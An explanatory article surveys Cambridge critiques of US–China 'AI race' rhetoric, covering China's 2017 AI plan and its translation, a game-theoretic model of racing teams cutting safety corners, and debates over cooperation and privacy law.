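# Cambridge critiques of AI arms-race rhetoric and the case for US–China cooperation on AI

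## What is the AI race story, and who at Cambridge disputes it?

The AI race narrative is the story that the United States and China are in a contest over artificial intelligence (AI) that one will win and the other will lose. Since 2018, a small group of researchers at the University of Cambridge has argued that this story is exaggerated, that telling it is dangerous, and that it blocks cooperation both countries need. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works on the risks and governance of advanced AI, wrote or co-wrote most of the group's papers on the subject, including one with scholars in Beijing.

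### The plan of July 2017

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. The plan also committed China to "actively participate in global governance of AI". American readers focused on the 2030 goal. Eric Schmidt, of Google's parent company Alphabet, summed up the plan as "By 2030 they will dominate the industries of AI". Ó hÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020) point out in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* that this reading may be partly due to a disputed English translation. In November 2017 the magazine *Foreign Policy* ran an article headlined "The next space race is artificial intelligence".

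The journalist Yi-Ling Lu, in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), likewise says American fears of losing began with the 2017 plan. Lu cites a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* in which the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race. Lu has written with Ó hÉigeartaigh and so is not a neutral source, but *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, also supports the chronology. It sets the Chinese goal beside Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world", then describes the American response in early 2019, when the White House launched an American AI Initiative and the Defense Department launched an AI strategy. *Killer Apps* also warns that the "AI arms race" narrative rests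 on a mistaken view of the risks, so the story already had critics outside Cambridge in 2019.

The Trump administration was still telling this story in July 2025, when it called its AI action plan "Winning the AI Race". Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* describes the policy as treating AI like a contest with one finish line and one victor. President Trump said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026.

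### The Cambridge authors and their colleagues in Beijing

Most of this work comes from two Cambridge institutes. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) studies global risks from new technologies and other human activity, and Ó hÉigeartaigh was its founding executive director. He also helped to set up the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) in 2015 and 2016, a collaboration of Cambridge with Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. While heading CSER, he wrote the first paper in the series with Stephen Cave, then executive director of CFI. The manuscript is dated 15 November 2017, four months after the Chinese plan appeared. It shared the best paper award at a conference on AI, ethics and society early in 2018. The Partnership on AI, an organisation that brings together the leading AI firms, sponsored the prize, according to CSER's *Best Paper Award* (2018).

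Ó hÉigeartaigh, who used to run CSER, is now a professor and programme director at CFI and associate director of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity. He also directs AI: Futures and Responsibility, a programme that CSER and CFI share. His profile at the university's Centre for Science and Policy mentions projects with research leaders in China and a co-chairing role on international AI governance at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He therefore has better access to Chinese views than most Western commentators, but also a professional stake in dialogue with China, which may influence his reports of a strong Chinese appetite for it.

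Three of the 2020 paper's five authors, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone and Yang Liu, were at CFI. Yi Zeng was at the Research Center for AI Ethics and Safety of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and Zhe Liu was at Peking University's Centre for Philosophy and the Future of Humanity. All but Whittlestone also gave the China-UK Research Centre for AI Ethics and Governance in Beijing as an address. They published the paper in Chinese and English, and Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh started a series of translations of influential papers and reports. The US Commerce Department has since put the Beijing Academy on its Entity List of foreign bodies to which exports need a licence. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI policy, wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that the listing had further complicated cooperation between the US and China.

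Haydn Belfield, then a researcher at CSER, was not an author of the 2020 paper, though its authors thanked him for comments and drew on his study of activism among AI researchers. His own contribution to the argument about races came two years later. The main works, in order, are these:

- 2018: Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, assess the dangers of race talk and of an actual race, and look for other ways to describe the rush to develop AI.
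- 2020: Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues argue that misunderstanding plays a larger part in the mistrust between East and West than people suppose, and that countries can agree on rules without agreeing on values.
- 2022: Belfield and Christian Ruhl, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warn policymakers to beware of claims of new arms races.
- 2025: Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, disputes that the United States and China are in a race for dominance through AI; he and Loke make a shorter case about China's strategy in The Wire China.
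- 2026: Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, in *When the Chips Are Down*, trace how technology companies and investors used the race story in Washington.

The AI & Geopolitics Project, a separate Cambridge group led by Verity Harding, makes a similar argument. In June 2026 the Bennett School, the university's school of public policy, presented the project's anthology of essays disputing the view of AI as a zero-sum competition. The contributors come from diplomacy, economics and national security.

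### The terms of the dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Some definitions are stricter, such as the one in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), which requires a system to do most such tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. The paper cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have shortened quickly since then. Many people now expect AGI within ten years, and a few think it is already here.

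Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in every area. Rendall and colleagues suggest it could perhaps be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. Since September 2026 the Trump administration has also used the word for AI in general, which makes American official statements easy to misread. The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short, because AI systems that can do AI research could help build better systems, which would be better still at that research. Theorists call this repeating process an intelligence explosion. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change much.

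A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could dominate every rival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) explain in *Against racing to AGI* that a state or company with such an advantage can use its AI systems to take control over others, for instance by overwhelming them militarily. This idea makes the strongest version of the race story urgent. If AGI leads quickly to superintelligence, and superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage, then a lead of some months at the right moment could decide the race permanently, and coming second would be worth very little. Each step is open to question, and the LessWrong essay treats the possibility of a decisive advantage as a premise that needs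 its own defence. Even so, in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

Export controls are the US rules that limit the sale of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. The Biden administration introduced sweeping ones in October 2022. An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run because its developer has released its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in 2025 that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, had set the world standard for such models. Open-weight models matter to the race story because a developer that releases its parameters lets its rivals use them.

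### Three things called a race

Much of the disagreement over the Cambridge work arises because people use "race" to mean ordinary economic competition, a military arms race, or a race to build superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh had already distinguished these meanings in 2019, in the slides for his talk *AGI: Racing and cooperating*.

In ordinary commercial and technological competition, governments publish national strategies and firms compete for researchers, customers and emerging markets. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* compares economic victory in AI to securing oil rather than building nuclear weapons. A country can do badly in such a contest for years and recover. Ó hÉigeartaigh's slides describe many competitions with different and changing leaders, and note that competition can drive innovation. The Cambridge authors accept all of this. The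 abstract of the 2018 paper concedes that race rhetoric "reflects real shifts in strategy", citing the struggle over limited talent and China's announced ambitions. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke call AI rivalry between the US and China inevitable for now.

A military arms race is a narrower matter, in which each side builds AI into its weapons and command systems because it fears that the other will. The Cambridge critics also take this danger seriously, and see it as a reason for agreements. In 2020 Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues gave the examples of automated targeting and automated military decisions, the second of which could escalate a conflict faster than people can judge what is happening. They wrote that such systems may give a country an advantage, but that without international standards the overall effect may be destabilising. They object to describing AI as a whole as an arms race, because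 most of it has nothing to do with weapons.

The remaining race is the one to superintelligence for a decisive strategic advantage. On a 2019 slide, Ó hÉigeartaigh treated AGI as speculative, but suggested that if it one day seemed imminent, governments might conclude that there was no room for many winners. "Beliefs matter", he noted. By 2025 the question was whether China was already racing, and he and Loke answered that "China is not presently racing towards AGI." They think American companies are racing one another to AGI and invoking the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it.

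The Cambridge authors accept the commercial competition and the military danger, but dispute that China has joined the race to superintelligence. Pointing to China's chip industry, or to its army's interest in AI, therefore doesn't rebut them. They caused some of this confusion themselves. A long passage from the 2025 paper, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces, applies the word "fiction" to the narrative of a race "for global dominance". Dominance could be commercial or military as easily as it could come from superintelligence, and the passage's qualifications ("in significant regards", "in its stronger forms") are easy to miss under a title like *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. Lu is more careful in Transformer, calling the story of a US–China race overstated and the specific story of a race towards decisive strategic advantage the "dangerous fiction".

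### Three claims that can come apart

The Cambridge critics make three claims: that talk of an AI race does harm, that China is not racing to superintelligence, and that rivals can cooperate on AI risk. They and their readers often treat these as a single claim, but each needs a different kind of evidence.

To show that race talk does harm, critics have to show that it changed what governments or companies did. This is difficult because rhetoric and strategy tend to change together, as Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged from the start. Whether China is racing depends on its plans, budgets and computing power. The answer can change within a year or two, as the 2025 article concedes with the word "presently". The case for cooperation rests on precedents and on what the two governments have managed to agree on.

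The critics' claims can also undermine one another. If race rhetoric is as powerful and harmful as they fear, it may push China into the race, and their claim that China is not racing would no longer hold. Lu, following Ó hÉigeartaigh, calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Cooperation, however, does not depend on China staying out of the race. The Cold War powers raced to build nuclear weapons, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues cite that period as a case in which a community of arms control experts helped shape cooperation between enemies. Even if China had no interest in superintelligence, it might not cooperate, since two governments can fail to agree for reasons unrelated to a race.

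## How can talk of a race cause harm?

In their 2018 paper, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguish the dangers of talk of a race on its own, of a real race, and of somebody winning it. This lets them criticise the talk without first settling whether a race is under way, which was hard to say in November 2017.

### Talk, race and victory

Talk of a race can cause harm even if nobody is racing. Deciding what a society wants from AI is slow and involves many parties, and Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh fear that people will neglect it if they think only arriving first matters. Chatham House (2023), the London foreign-policy institute, similarly argues that a country's capacity to use AI well might depend on a free press, the rule of law, economic equality and good education outside the sciences, but that these are difficult to discuss while everyone is thinking about a race.

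An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes the same problem in everyday regulation. Officials normally weigh a rule's drawbacks against its benefits. If a testing requirement would delay new AI systems by a month, they should count the delay as a drawback, since American superiority in AI has some value. But if they believe they are in a sprint that one side will win outright, a month's delay looks intolerable whatever the tests might prevent, and they stop weighing it against the benefits of testing.

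If talk of a race leads to a real one, companies and governments have an incentive to cut corners on safety and governance, and the risk of conflict rises. A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage has a reason to sabotage or attack it first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) also list damage to liberal democracy as a danger of racing.

Winning the race would also be dangerous, because it would concentrate power in the hands of whoever holds the technology. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh doubt that many states or groups could be trusted with such an advantage, and a trustworthy government can lose office to a worse one. People who urge their country to win usually assume its victory would be safe.

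The paper also suggests other ways to describe AI development. Governments and researchers could present AI as a shared means of solving global problems. They could stress the need to cooperate as AI enters safety-critical fields such as transport, where developers everywhere gain from pooling data on accidents. Or they could present responsible development as the way to keep the public's trust. These descriptions fit medicine and self-driving cars better than weapons or superintelligence, where one side's gain may really be the other's loss.

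Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh were speaking to a conference of AI researchers and ethicists, and they say the research community has a role in responding to these risks. Researchers had some bargaining power because companies were competing for a limited pool of them. The paper is only five pages long and mostly conceptual. It identifies ways race talk could do harm, but not how often it does.

### Why the team in the lead cuts corners

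The best-known account of corner-cutting predates the Chinese plan of 2017. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. They thanked Ó hÉigeartaigh for helpful discussions. They called this competition an "AI arms race", so people worried about safety were using the phrase years before Washington took it up.

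In a simple model of the race, two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by an amount D. Each team chooses a safety level s from 0 to 1, which is the chance that its AI will be safe if it is the first to build one. If the winner's AI is unsafe, there is a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the higher score wins. A team that is 0.2 behind can therefore win by setting its safety level slightly more than 0.2 below the leader's.

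Each team values its own safe AI at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values the other team's safe AI at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the leader chooses safety level s. If the trailing team accepts second place, it can expect s(1 − e), which is the chance that the leader's AI is safe multiplied by what that outcome is worth to the trailing team. To overtake, it must cut its own safety to just below s − D, and it can then expect roughly s − D. So it accepts second place only if

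s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses s = D/e, or 1 if D/e exceeds 1. Armstrong and colleagues give this result for teams with full information about each other.

For example, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4. Second place is then worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the trailing team, and overtaking is worth 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so the trailing team gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.7 instead, second place would be worth 0.35 and overtaking 0.5, so the trailing team would cut its precautions and win.

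The table shows how the outcome changes with enmity. Its last column uses the report's formula for the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, so the lead is not fixed.

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety level when D = 0.2 | Chance of disaster when D = 0.2 | Average chance of disaster, random lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 33% | 27% |
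| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 67% |

The teams' capabilities and the difficulty of controlling their systems are the same in every row. The risk rises only because each team minds more about the other's success. If race talk raises enmity, then in this model it raises the chance of disaster even if nothing else changes. The percentages are not forecasts, since nobody knows how to measure e for the United States and China.

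With a lead of 0.2, an increase in enmity from 0.2 to 0.3 raises the risk from zero to a third, while an increase from 0.9 to 1 adds only about two percentage points. Harsh rhetoric should therefore do the most harm between rivals who are still on tolerable terms, and add little risk between governments that already see each other's success as a catastrophe.

Enmity is also one of the few things in the model that people can easily change. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it by building trust between nations, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. "Friendly teams make friendly AIs," they write. They are less hopeful about changing how much a team gains by taking risks, because that depends mostly on the technology. Even so, they would direct research towards approaches where carelessness brings little advantage.

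Adding teams usually raises the risk, because the gap between the best two tends to shrink. At full enmity, with random capabilities between 0 and 1, the average risk is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. If Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are right that American companies are mainly racing one another, much of the danger would remain even if China were not in the race.

Surprisingly, knowing more about the teams' capabilities can increase the risk. Two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, run an average risk of 50 per cent at full enmity, against 67 per cent when both know everything. At enmity 0.5, the figures are zero and 42 per cent. A leader that sees a rival close behind knows it has to cut corners, whereas teams without this information have to choose one safety level for all cases. Race talk consists largely of reports about who is ahead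 and by how much, so on this account even accurate reports can be dangerous. However, the report acknowledges that secrecy is a poor remedy because it makes trust and agreements harder to achieve.

### Rules, repeated play and misjudged leads

The model does not include a government. Suppose a regulator requires both teams to keep a safety level of at least 0.5. A leader with a lead of 0.2 can then choose 0.7, because the trailing team could overtake only by breaking the rule. At full enmity, the chance of disaster falls from 80 per cent to 30 per cent, even though the teams are just as hostile. An enforceable rule would therefore make hostile rhetoric much less dangerous. The rhetoric would do the most damage by keeping governments from agreeing on the rule.

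Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports on an essay in which Lane Fox, a digital entrepreneur and member of the House of Lords, uses aviation as a precedent for AI. She attributes the safety of flying to decades of shared vigilance and institutional learning, and thinks AI companies treat safety as a hurdle instead. Airlines compete fiercely under common rules, but none hopes to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and governments can ground an unsafe aircraft much more easily than they can inspect a rival state's secret AI project.

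The model also covers only one contest, with one winner. In practice, companies release one system after another, so a team can match its rival's caution in the next round or retaliate if the rival cuts corners. Repeated play can therefore sustain caution that a single race would not. It can also erode caution, if each side relaxes its precautions a little whenever the other does.

Race talk can also cause harm by making a rival seem closer, as well as more hateful. In the version above, both teams know the size of the lead, D, exactly. Suppose instead that the true lead is 0.4 and enmity is 0.5. The leader could choose a safety level of 0.8 without being overtaken, which leaves a 20 per cent chance of disaster. If alarming reports persuade it that its lead is only 0.2, it will choose 0.4 and triple the risk unnecessarily.

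During the Cold War, inflated estimates of Soviet strength led American officials to make policy around a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap", neither of which existed. He and Heeks repeat this example from the literature as a warning in *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, their review of 62 academic publications along with major policy documents.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several of these simplifications, noting that a fuller model could include vague information about capability, unequal levels of enmity between teams, and a process that unfolds over time. They also assume that safety work always slows a team down. Some safety work instead helps a team get ahead, since a system that reliably does what its users want is easier to sell, and a team that believed this would have less reason to skimp on safety.

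### Later criticism of the metaphor

Since 2018 many writers have objected to the word "race", and still more to "arms race". He and Heeks explain that talk of an arms race or a cold war presents the other state as a threat great enough to justify exceptional measures, and invites comparison with the contest between the United States and the Soviet Union. They trace the phrase "AI cold war" to an October 2018 article in *Wired*. They also report the case for treating AI as a security matter: most AI has both civilian and military uses, it spreads more easily than missiles do, and armed forces are investing in it.

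Paul Scharre of CNAS accepts the military danger of AI but rejects the arms-race metaphor. In CNAS's *Killer Apps*, he argued that the perception of a race would prompt everyone to rush unsafe systems into use. A later CNAS article (2021) compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, which have countless uses, rather than to a weapon like a missile or a tank. In an interview with Rodriguez, recorded in October 2025, Scharre pointed out that AI accounted for about 1 per cent of the US Defense Department's budget. That is a fair argument against an arms race in the traditional sense of runaway military spending, but it has little bearing on a race to superintelligence, which private companies would mostly pay for.

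McInerney (2024), in *Yellow Techno-Peril*, thinks most critics overlook the racial fear in American talk about China. She places the AI arms race in the long history of "Yellow Peril" stories about Asian threats to the West. If she is right, correcting mistaken estimates of Chinese capability will not be enough to end the fear, because those estimates were never its only source.

*Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026), from Cambridge's AI & Geopolitics Project, is the fullest collection of such criticism. Its contributors agree that the metaphor misleads but differ about what it hides. Verity Harding, who led global public policy at the AI company DeepMind from 2016 to 2020, regards competition between nations as inevitable but worries about the belief that it has a finish line. Since nobody knows where the line is, she writes, the only rule becomes "don't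 slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up". She would prefer politicians to remember the Space Race, which she values for the diplomacy and international rules that came out of it.

In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle considers the arms-race metaphor harmful for every country except the United States and China, because it turns AI policy into a matter of choosing a side. She notes that Vietnam has instead combined a domestic champion and its own language models with foreign partnerships. The metaphor persists partly because the leading AI companies really are in something close to a zero-sum contest. They are a few large firms competing for the same customers, and most of them are American or Chinese, so people project the companies' rivalry onto the two countries. But one country's growth doesn't have to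 come at another's expense, and the equipment that AI needs comes from supply chains that cross many borders.

The most data comes from *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026), for which Turobov and his colleagues analysed 1,041 policy documents from international bodies including the United Nations, the OECD, NATO, the African Union and the G20. They expected these bodies to split along geopolitical lines but found them converging on similar priorities, such as accountability for algorithms and data protection, and pursuing them by different methods. On transparency, for instance, the Asia-Pacific forum APEC relies on officials who authorise the use of AI, while the South-East Asian association ASEAN wants people to know when an AI system affects a decision about them.

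Turobov concludes that Western governments, preoccupied with the race, are failing to notice a system of cooperation that others are building. But the documents span a decade in which race talk became commonplace, and the bodies converged anyway. Perhaps such talk is not much of an obstacle to cooperation, at least when cooperation means agreeing on shared principles. Those are easy to endorse, however, and race talk may be more of an obstacle to the agreements that would matter most in the Armstrong model, in which rivals accept limits that slow them down.

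John Palfrey, president of the MacArthur Foundation, which gives grants for AI governance, makes a related argument in his essay for the anthology. He says the race story presents AI as so unprecedented that older methods of international cooperation no longer apply. As counterexamples, he cites the AI principles that the G20 adopted in 2019 and the Global Partnership on AI, which France and Canada led the following year. Both show that governments could cooperate on AI while the race story was spreading, though neither required the United States or China to give up a capability it wanted.

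### The self-fulfilling prophecy

A self-fulfilling prophecy is a false belief that makes people act in ways that turn it true. For example, depositors who hear that a sound bank is about to fail may withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. Critics argue that talk of an AI race works the same way. American leaders say that China is racing to superintelligence when it is not, and they relax safety rules and speed up their own programmes to stay ahead. Chinese leaders, who had other priorities, see this and conclude that they must keep up. The Americans then point to the new Chinese programme as proof that they were right.

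Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had this danger in mind when they treated race talk as a risk in its own right. Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to it in 2025. According to MINT Lab's *AI in War and by the Military*, he is concerned that race talk legitimises cutting corners on safety and speeds up military adoption. Both effects would occur inside the United States before China reacted, so race talk could do some of its damage even if Beijing ignored it.

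Harding describes another version, which concerns countries outside the contest. She argues that if governments such as Britain's or Canada's accept that only two superpowers can compete in AI, they will side with one of them and leave only two competitors. "By believing it to be true, you make it true," she told *Wired* (Khalili, 2026, *Former DeepMind Exec Thinks the AI Arms Race Could End in Disaster*). She proposes that a group of middle powers pool their strengths instead, for example Canada's critical minerals, Britain's researchers and India's scale. This version is easier to believe than the one about Beijing, because it requires only that smaller countries act on what they think their options are.

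### Do the words matter, or only the rivalry?

Many people in Washington would reply that talk of a race is a symptom of the rivalry between the United States and China, not its cause. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American defence think tank, argues that the two countries compete over technology because they want different world orders, and that AI is a means of gaining the power to shape that order. On this view, governments would keep competing even if they stopped calling it a race.

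The objection has force, because the two countries disagree about Taiwan, trade and much else, and a change of vocabulary would not settle those disputes. In the model's terms, NIPP is saying that political aims fix the value of e and that speeches only reflect it. But e measures how bad it would be if the other side succeeded with a future technology that nobody has seen. A judgement about something so uncertain is more open to persuasion than a judgement about a disputed border. Political aims could set the general level of hostility while rhetoric determines whether people extend it to AI.

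An experiment could test whether rhetoric has an effect of its own. It would give officials or voters the same facts about Chinese AI, described to half of them as a race and to the other half as a shared risk, and then ask which safety rules they support. Any difference would come from the words, since the rivalry would be the same for both groups. The weakness of such experiments is that people may change their answers on a questionnaire without any law changing as a result.

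Historical cases in which people acted on a false belief are closer to actual policy. The best example is the missile gap, a supposed Soviet lead that did not exist, so the belief in it must have caused part of the American response. But this is evidence about a false estimate more than about a metaphor, and Americans believed the estimate partly because the hostility between the United States and the Soviet Union was real.

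Another approach is to trace how decisions are made inside governments, because domestic pressures can lock states into competitions as firmly as any real strategic need. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of war at King's College London, shows this in his essay for the anthology, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy. A study in the programme of BISA (2026), the British International Studies Association's conference, examines such pressures by comparing what three American defence companies, Palantir, Anduril and Shield AI, say about AI threats with the government contracts they receive. It is hard to show that officials would have decided differently without talk of a race, and the same problem arises with the lobbyists who used the race story to oppose regulation.

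Race talk also does not always have the effect the critics fear. The historian Niall Ferguson believes the race is real, but he wants arms control for AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. During the Cold War, too, people who warned of an arms race were often arguing for treaties to limit it. The harm may come from the narrower claim that the race can be won and that winning would make the winner safe.

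It is hardest to establish whether American rhetoric has changed Chinese decisions, because American actions accompanied it. He and Heeks report that Chinese officials accuse the US of a "cold war mentality" for restricting Chinese companies' access to technology, and have vowed to counter such "containment". Those complaints are about the restrictions as much as the rhetoric. To isolate the effect of the rhetoric, a critic would need to find a Chinese decision that responded to American talk of a race before the sweeping export controls of October 2022. Even that would not be conclusive, since Washington had already put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List in 2019.

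## Do China and the West distrust each other on AI through misunderstanding or real disagreement?

If people fear a rival's success partly because they misunderstand the rival, better information should make the rivalry less dangerous. The paper that the Cambridge group published with colleagues in Beijing in 2020 is based on this hope. How far the hope is justified depends on how much of the distrust comes from misunderstanding.

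### A workshop on trust

The paper grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2019, with participants from Cambridge and Bath, universities in China, Hong Kong and Japan, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Berggruen Institute's China Center. Several said they knew of meetings on the geopolitics of Chinese AI whose organisers had excluded Chinese participants. No American university is listed, although the paper singles out mistrust between the United States and China. People who attend a workshop on trust are also more likely than most to think trust is possible. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues acknowledge that the group did not represent the full range of views in the participants' regions.

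Their list of barriers to cooperation begins with mistrust, which they trace to political tension and to a belief that Eastern and Western philosophy lead to irreconcilable values. American officials had made it worse. Patrick Shanahan, then deputy secretary of defence, told his staff in an email that plenty of people talked about the threat from AI, and that "we want to be the threat". Language, distance and immigration rules are more ordinary barriers. The authors also doubt whether principles agreed among experts can restrain the two governments or the largest companies. Some uses of AI, such as those in health care, may call for different rules in different places, so countries first have to work out where they need common ones.

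Their central claim is that misunderstandings do more to undermine trust, "relative to fundamental disagreements, than is often supposed". This is weaker than saying that most of the mistrust comes from misunderstanding. If people generally attributed a tenth of the mistrust to misunderstanding and the true share were a third, the claim would be correct, but real disagreement would still account for two-thirds. The authors expect deep disagreements to persist about the relationship between the individual and the state, and about how closely civilian industry should work with the armed forces. They rely on examples and do not try to measure either share.

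Some of these examples are persuasive. Chinese researchers usually read English, while few Western ones read Chinese, so Chinese researchers know Western work better than Western researchers know theirs. Widely reported American figures for China's public spending on AI research may have been wrong by a factor of ten. But the authors also mention the West's repeated failures to predict whether China would liberalise. Many Western observers expected China to become more democratic as it grew richer. That misunderstanding made them trust China more, and their trust has since fallen partly because they corrected it.

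### One phrase in the plan of 2017

The translation dispute is about the 2030 goal in China's 2017 AI plan. In the State Council notice that contains the plan, *国务院关于印发新一代人工智能发展规划的通知* (2017), the goal is for China to become 世界主要人工智能创新中心, literally "world main artificial intelligence innovation centre". The adjective *zhuyao* can mean main, primary or major. Chinese has no articles, so an English translator has to choose between "a" and "the".

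DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) translates China's goal as becoming "the world's primary AI innovation center". Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues prefer "a primary AI innovation center of the world", which allows for other centers. They took this wording from Fu Ying, a former Chinese diplomat, and workshop participants gave them the same version. Fu Ying wrote that China did not aim to be "'the' only or exclusive center", as Gabbott reports in *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*.

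Fu Ying has an obvious interest in the softer reading, but news reports from July 2017 partly support it. Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) gives the goal as "a major center for AI innovation", and Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines on Developing AI* gives it as "a global innovation center". *China announces goal of AI leadership by 2030*, from the American news agency Associated Press, also uses "a" before "leading world center". But Wang (2017), in *China aims to build leading AI industry by 2030* for China's state broadcaster CGTN, wrote "the world's premier AI innovation center" eleven days before DigiChina published its translation. The article credits Reuters for some of its material, so the phrase may not be CGTN's own. Still, a Chinese state outlet printed it, which makes it hard to blame the stronger reading on Western translators.

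Even with "the" changed to "a", the document contains a good deal of competitive language. The State Council wants China's AI to reach a world-leading level overall and to occupy the "commanding heights" of the technology. It also speaks of building a first-mover advantage and calls AI a new focus of international competition. An American official who read the plan in fluent Chinese would have found reasons to worry, but also long passages on ageing, hospitals and pollution, and a frank list of Chinese weaknesses in basic theory and high-end chips.

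The translators of China's AI plan disagreed about what it meant, and Creemers, Triolo and colleagues' *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017) presents their three interpretations. Rogier Creemers compares the plan to a "Santa's list" and thinks it is a mistake to see it merely as "a Chinese ploy for world domination", because Chinese officials were mainly concerned with problems at home. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster see a science ministry trying to stay relevant while private companies do the important work. Elsa Kania thinks China clearly aspires to lead the world in the next generation of AI and might overtake the United States. They all worked from the same translation, so their differences must come from what they already thought about Chinese politics.

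Eric Schmidt's conclusion that China would "dominate the industries of AI" went further than any of these English versions. A better translation probably would not have changed his mind, because his argument does not depend on whether a translator writes "a" or "the". His article *The AI revolution and strategic competition with China* presents the contest as one between democracies and a new form of authoritarianism, though he also wants the two countries to keep working together on health care and climate change.

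A less famous translation problem, which may matter more for cooperation, is that Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". Wei Dai, commenting on LessWrong under fortyeridania's link post *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), objected that the translators had always chosen "security" in the part of the plan that deals with AI safety. English readers could therefore think that part was about protecting the state rather than preventing AI from going wrong. Machine translation has not ended such doubts. In 2026, another LessWrong discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, focused on half a sentence in a 140-page document, and one participant hesitated to draw a conclusion from a machine translation.

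### Privacy from companies and from the state

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues find errors on both sides about data privacy. Chinese observers tend to assume that the whole West is like the United States, and so overlook Europe's stricter rules. Westerners often assume that Chinese companies can do as they like with personal data, but Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues say that Chinese scholars had been writing about information ethics since at least 2005, drawing on Western work, and that the government had begun to act. The Ministry of Public Security investigated 683 apps in 2019 and banned 100 of them that November. Gabbott adds that the United States had no federal privacy law covering all types of data, and that only a handful of states had comprehensive laws of their own.

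Later events support the authors on this point, since Chinese technology companies now face a privacy law. China's Personal Information Protection Law came into force in November 2021. It requires companies to have a legal ground, such as consent, for handling personal data, and it gives people rights to see, correct and delete what a company holds about them. In 2022 the authorities fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan, more than a billion dollars, for breaking data rules.

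Chinese law protects privacy less well against the government. The 2021 law applies to state bodies, but they don't have to tell people that their data is being handled if telling them would impede official duties, and China has no independent courts to hold the security services to the law. In its 2017 plan, the State Council listed privacy violations among the dangers of AI and promised tougher penalties for data abuse. But it also wanted AI to detect changes in "group cognition" and psychology promptly, to keep society stable, and it asked for police products that combine video analysis with biometric identification.

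So Beijing restrains companies' use of data while expanding its own. American and European governments also spy on their citizens, sometimes unlawfully, but newspapers there can expose the practice and courts can stop it. The two sides differ over what limits a state should accept, which is close to the lasting disagreement the authors predicted about the individual and the state.

### Social credit and Xinjiang

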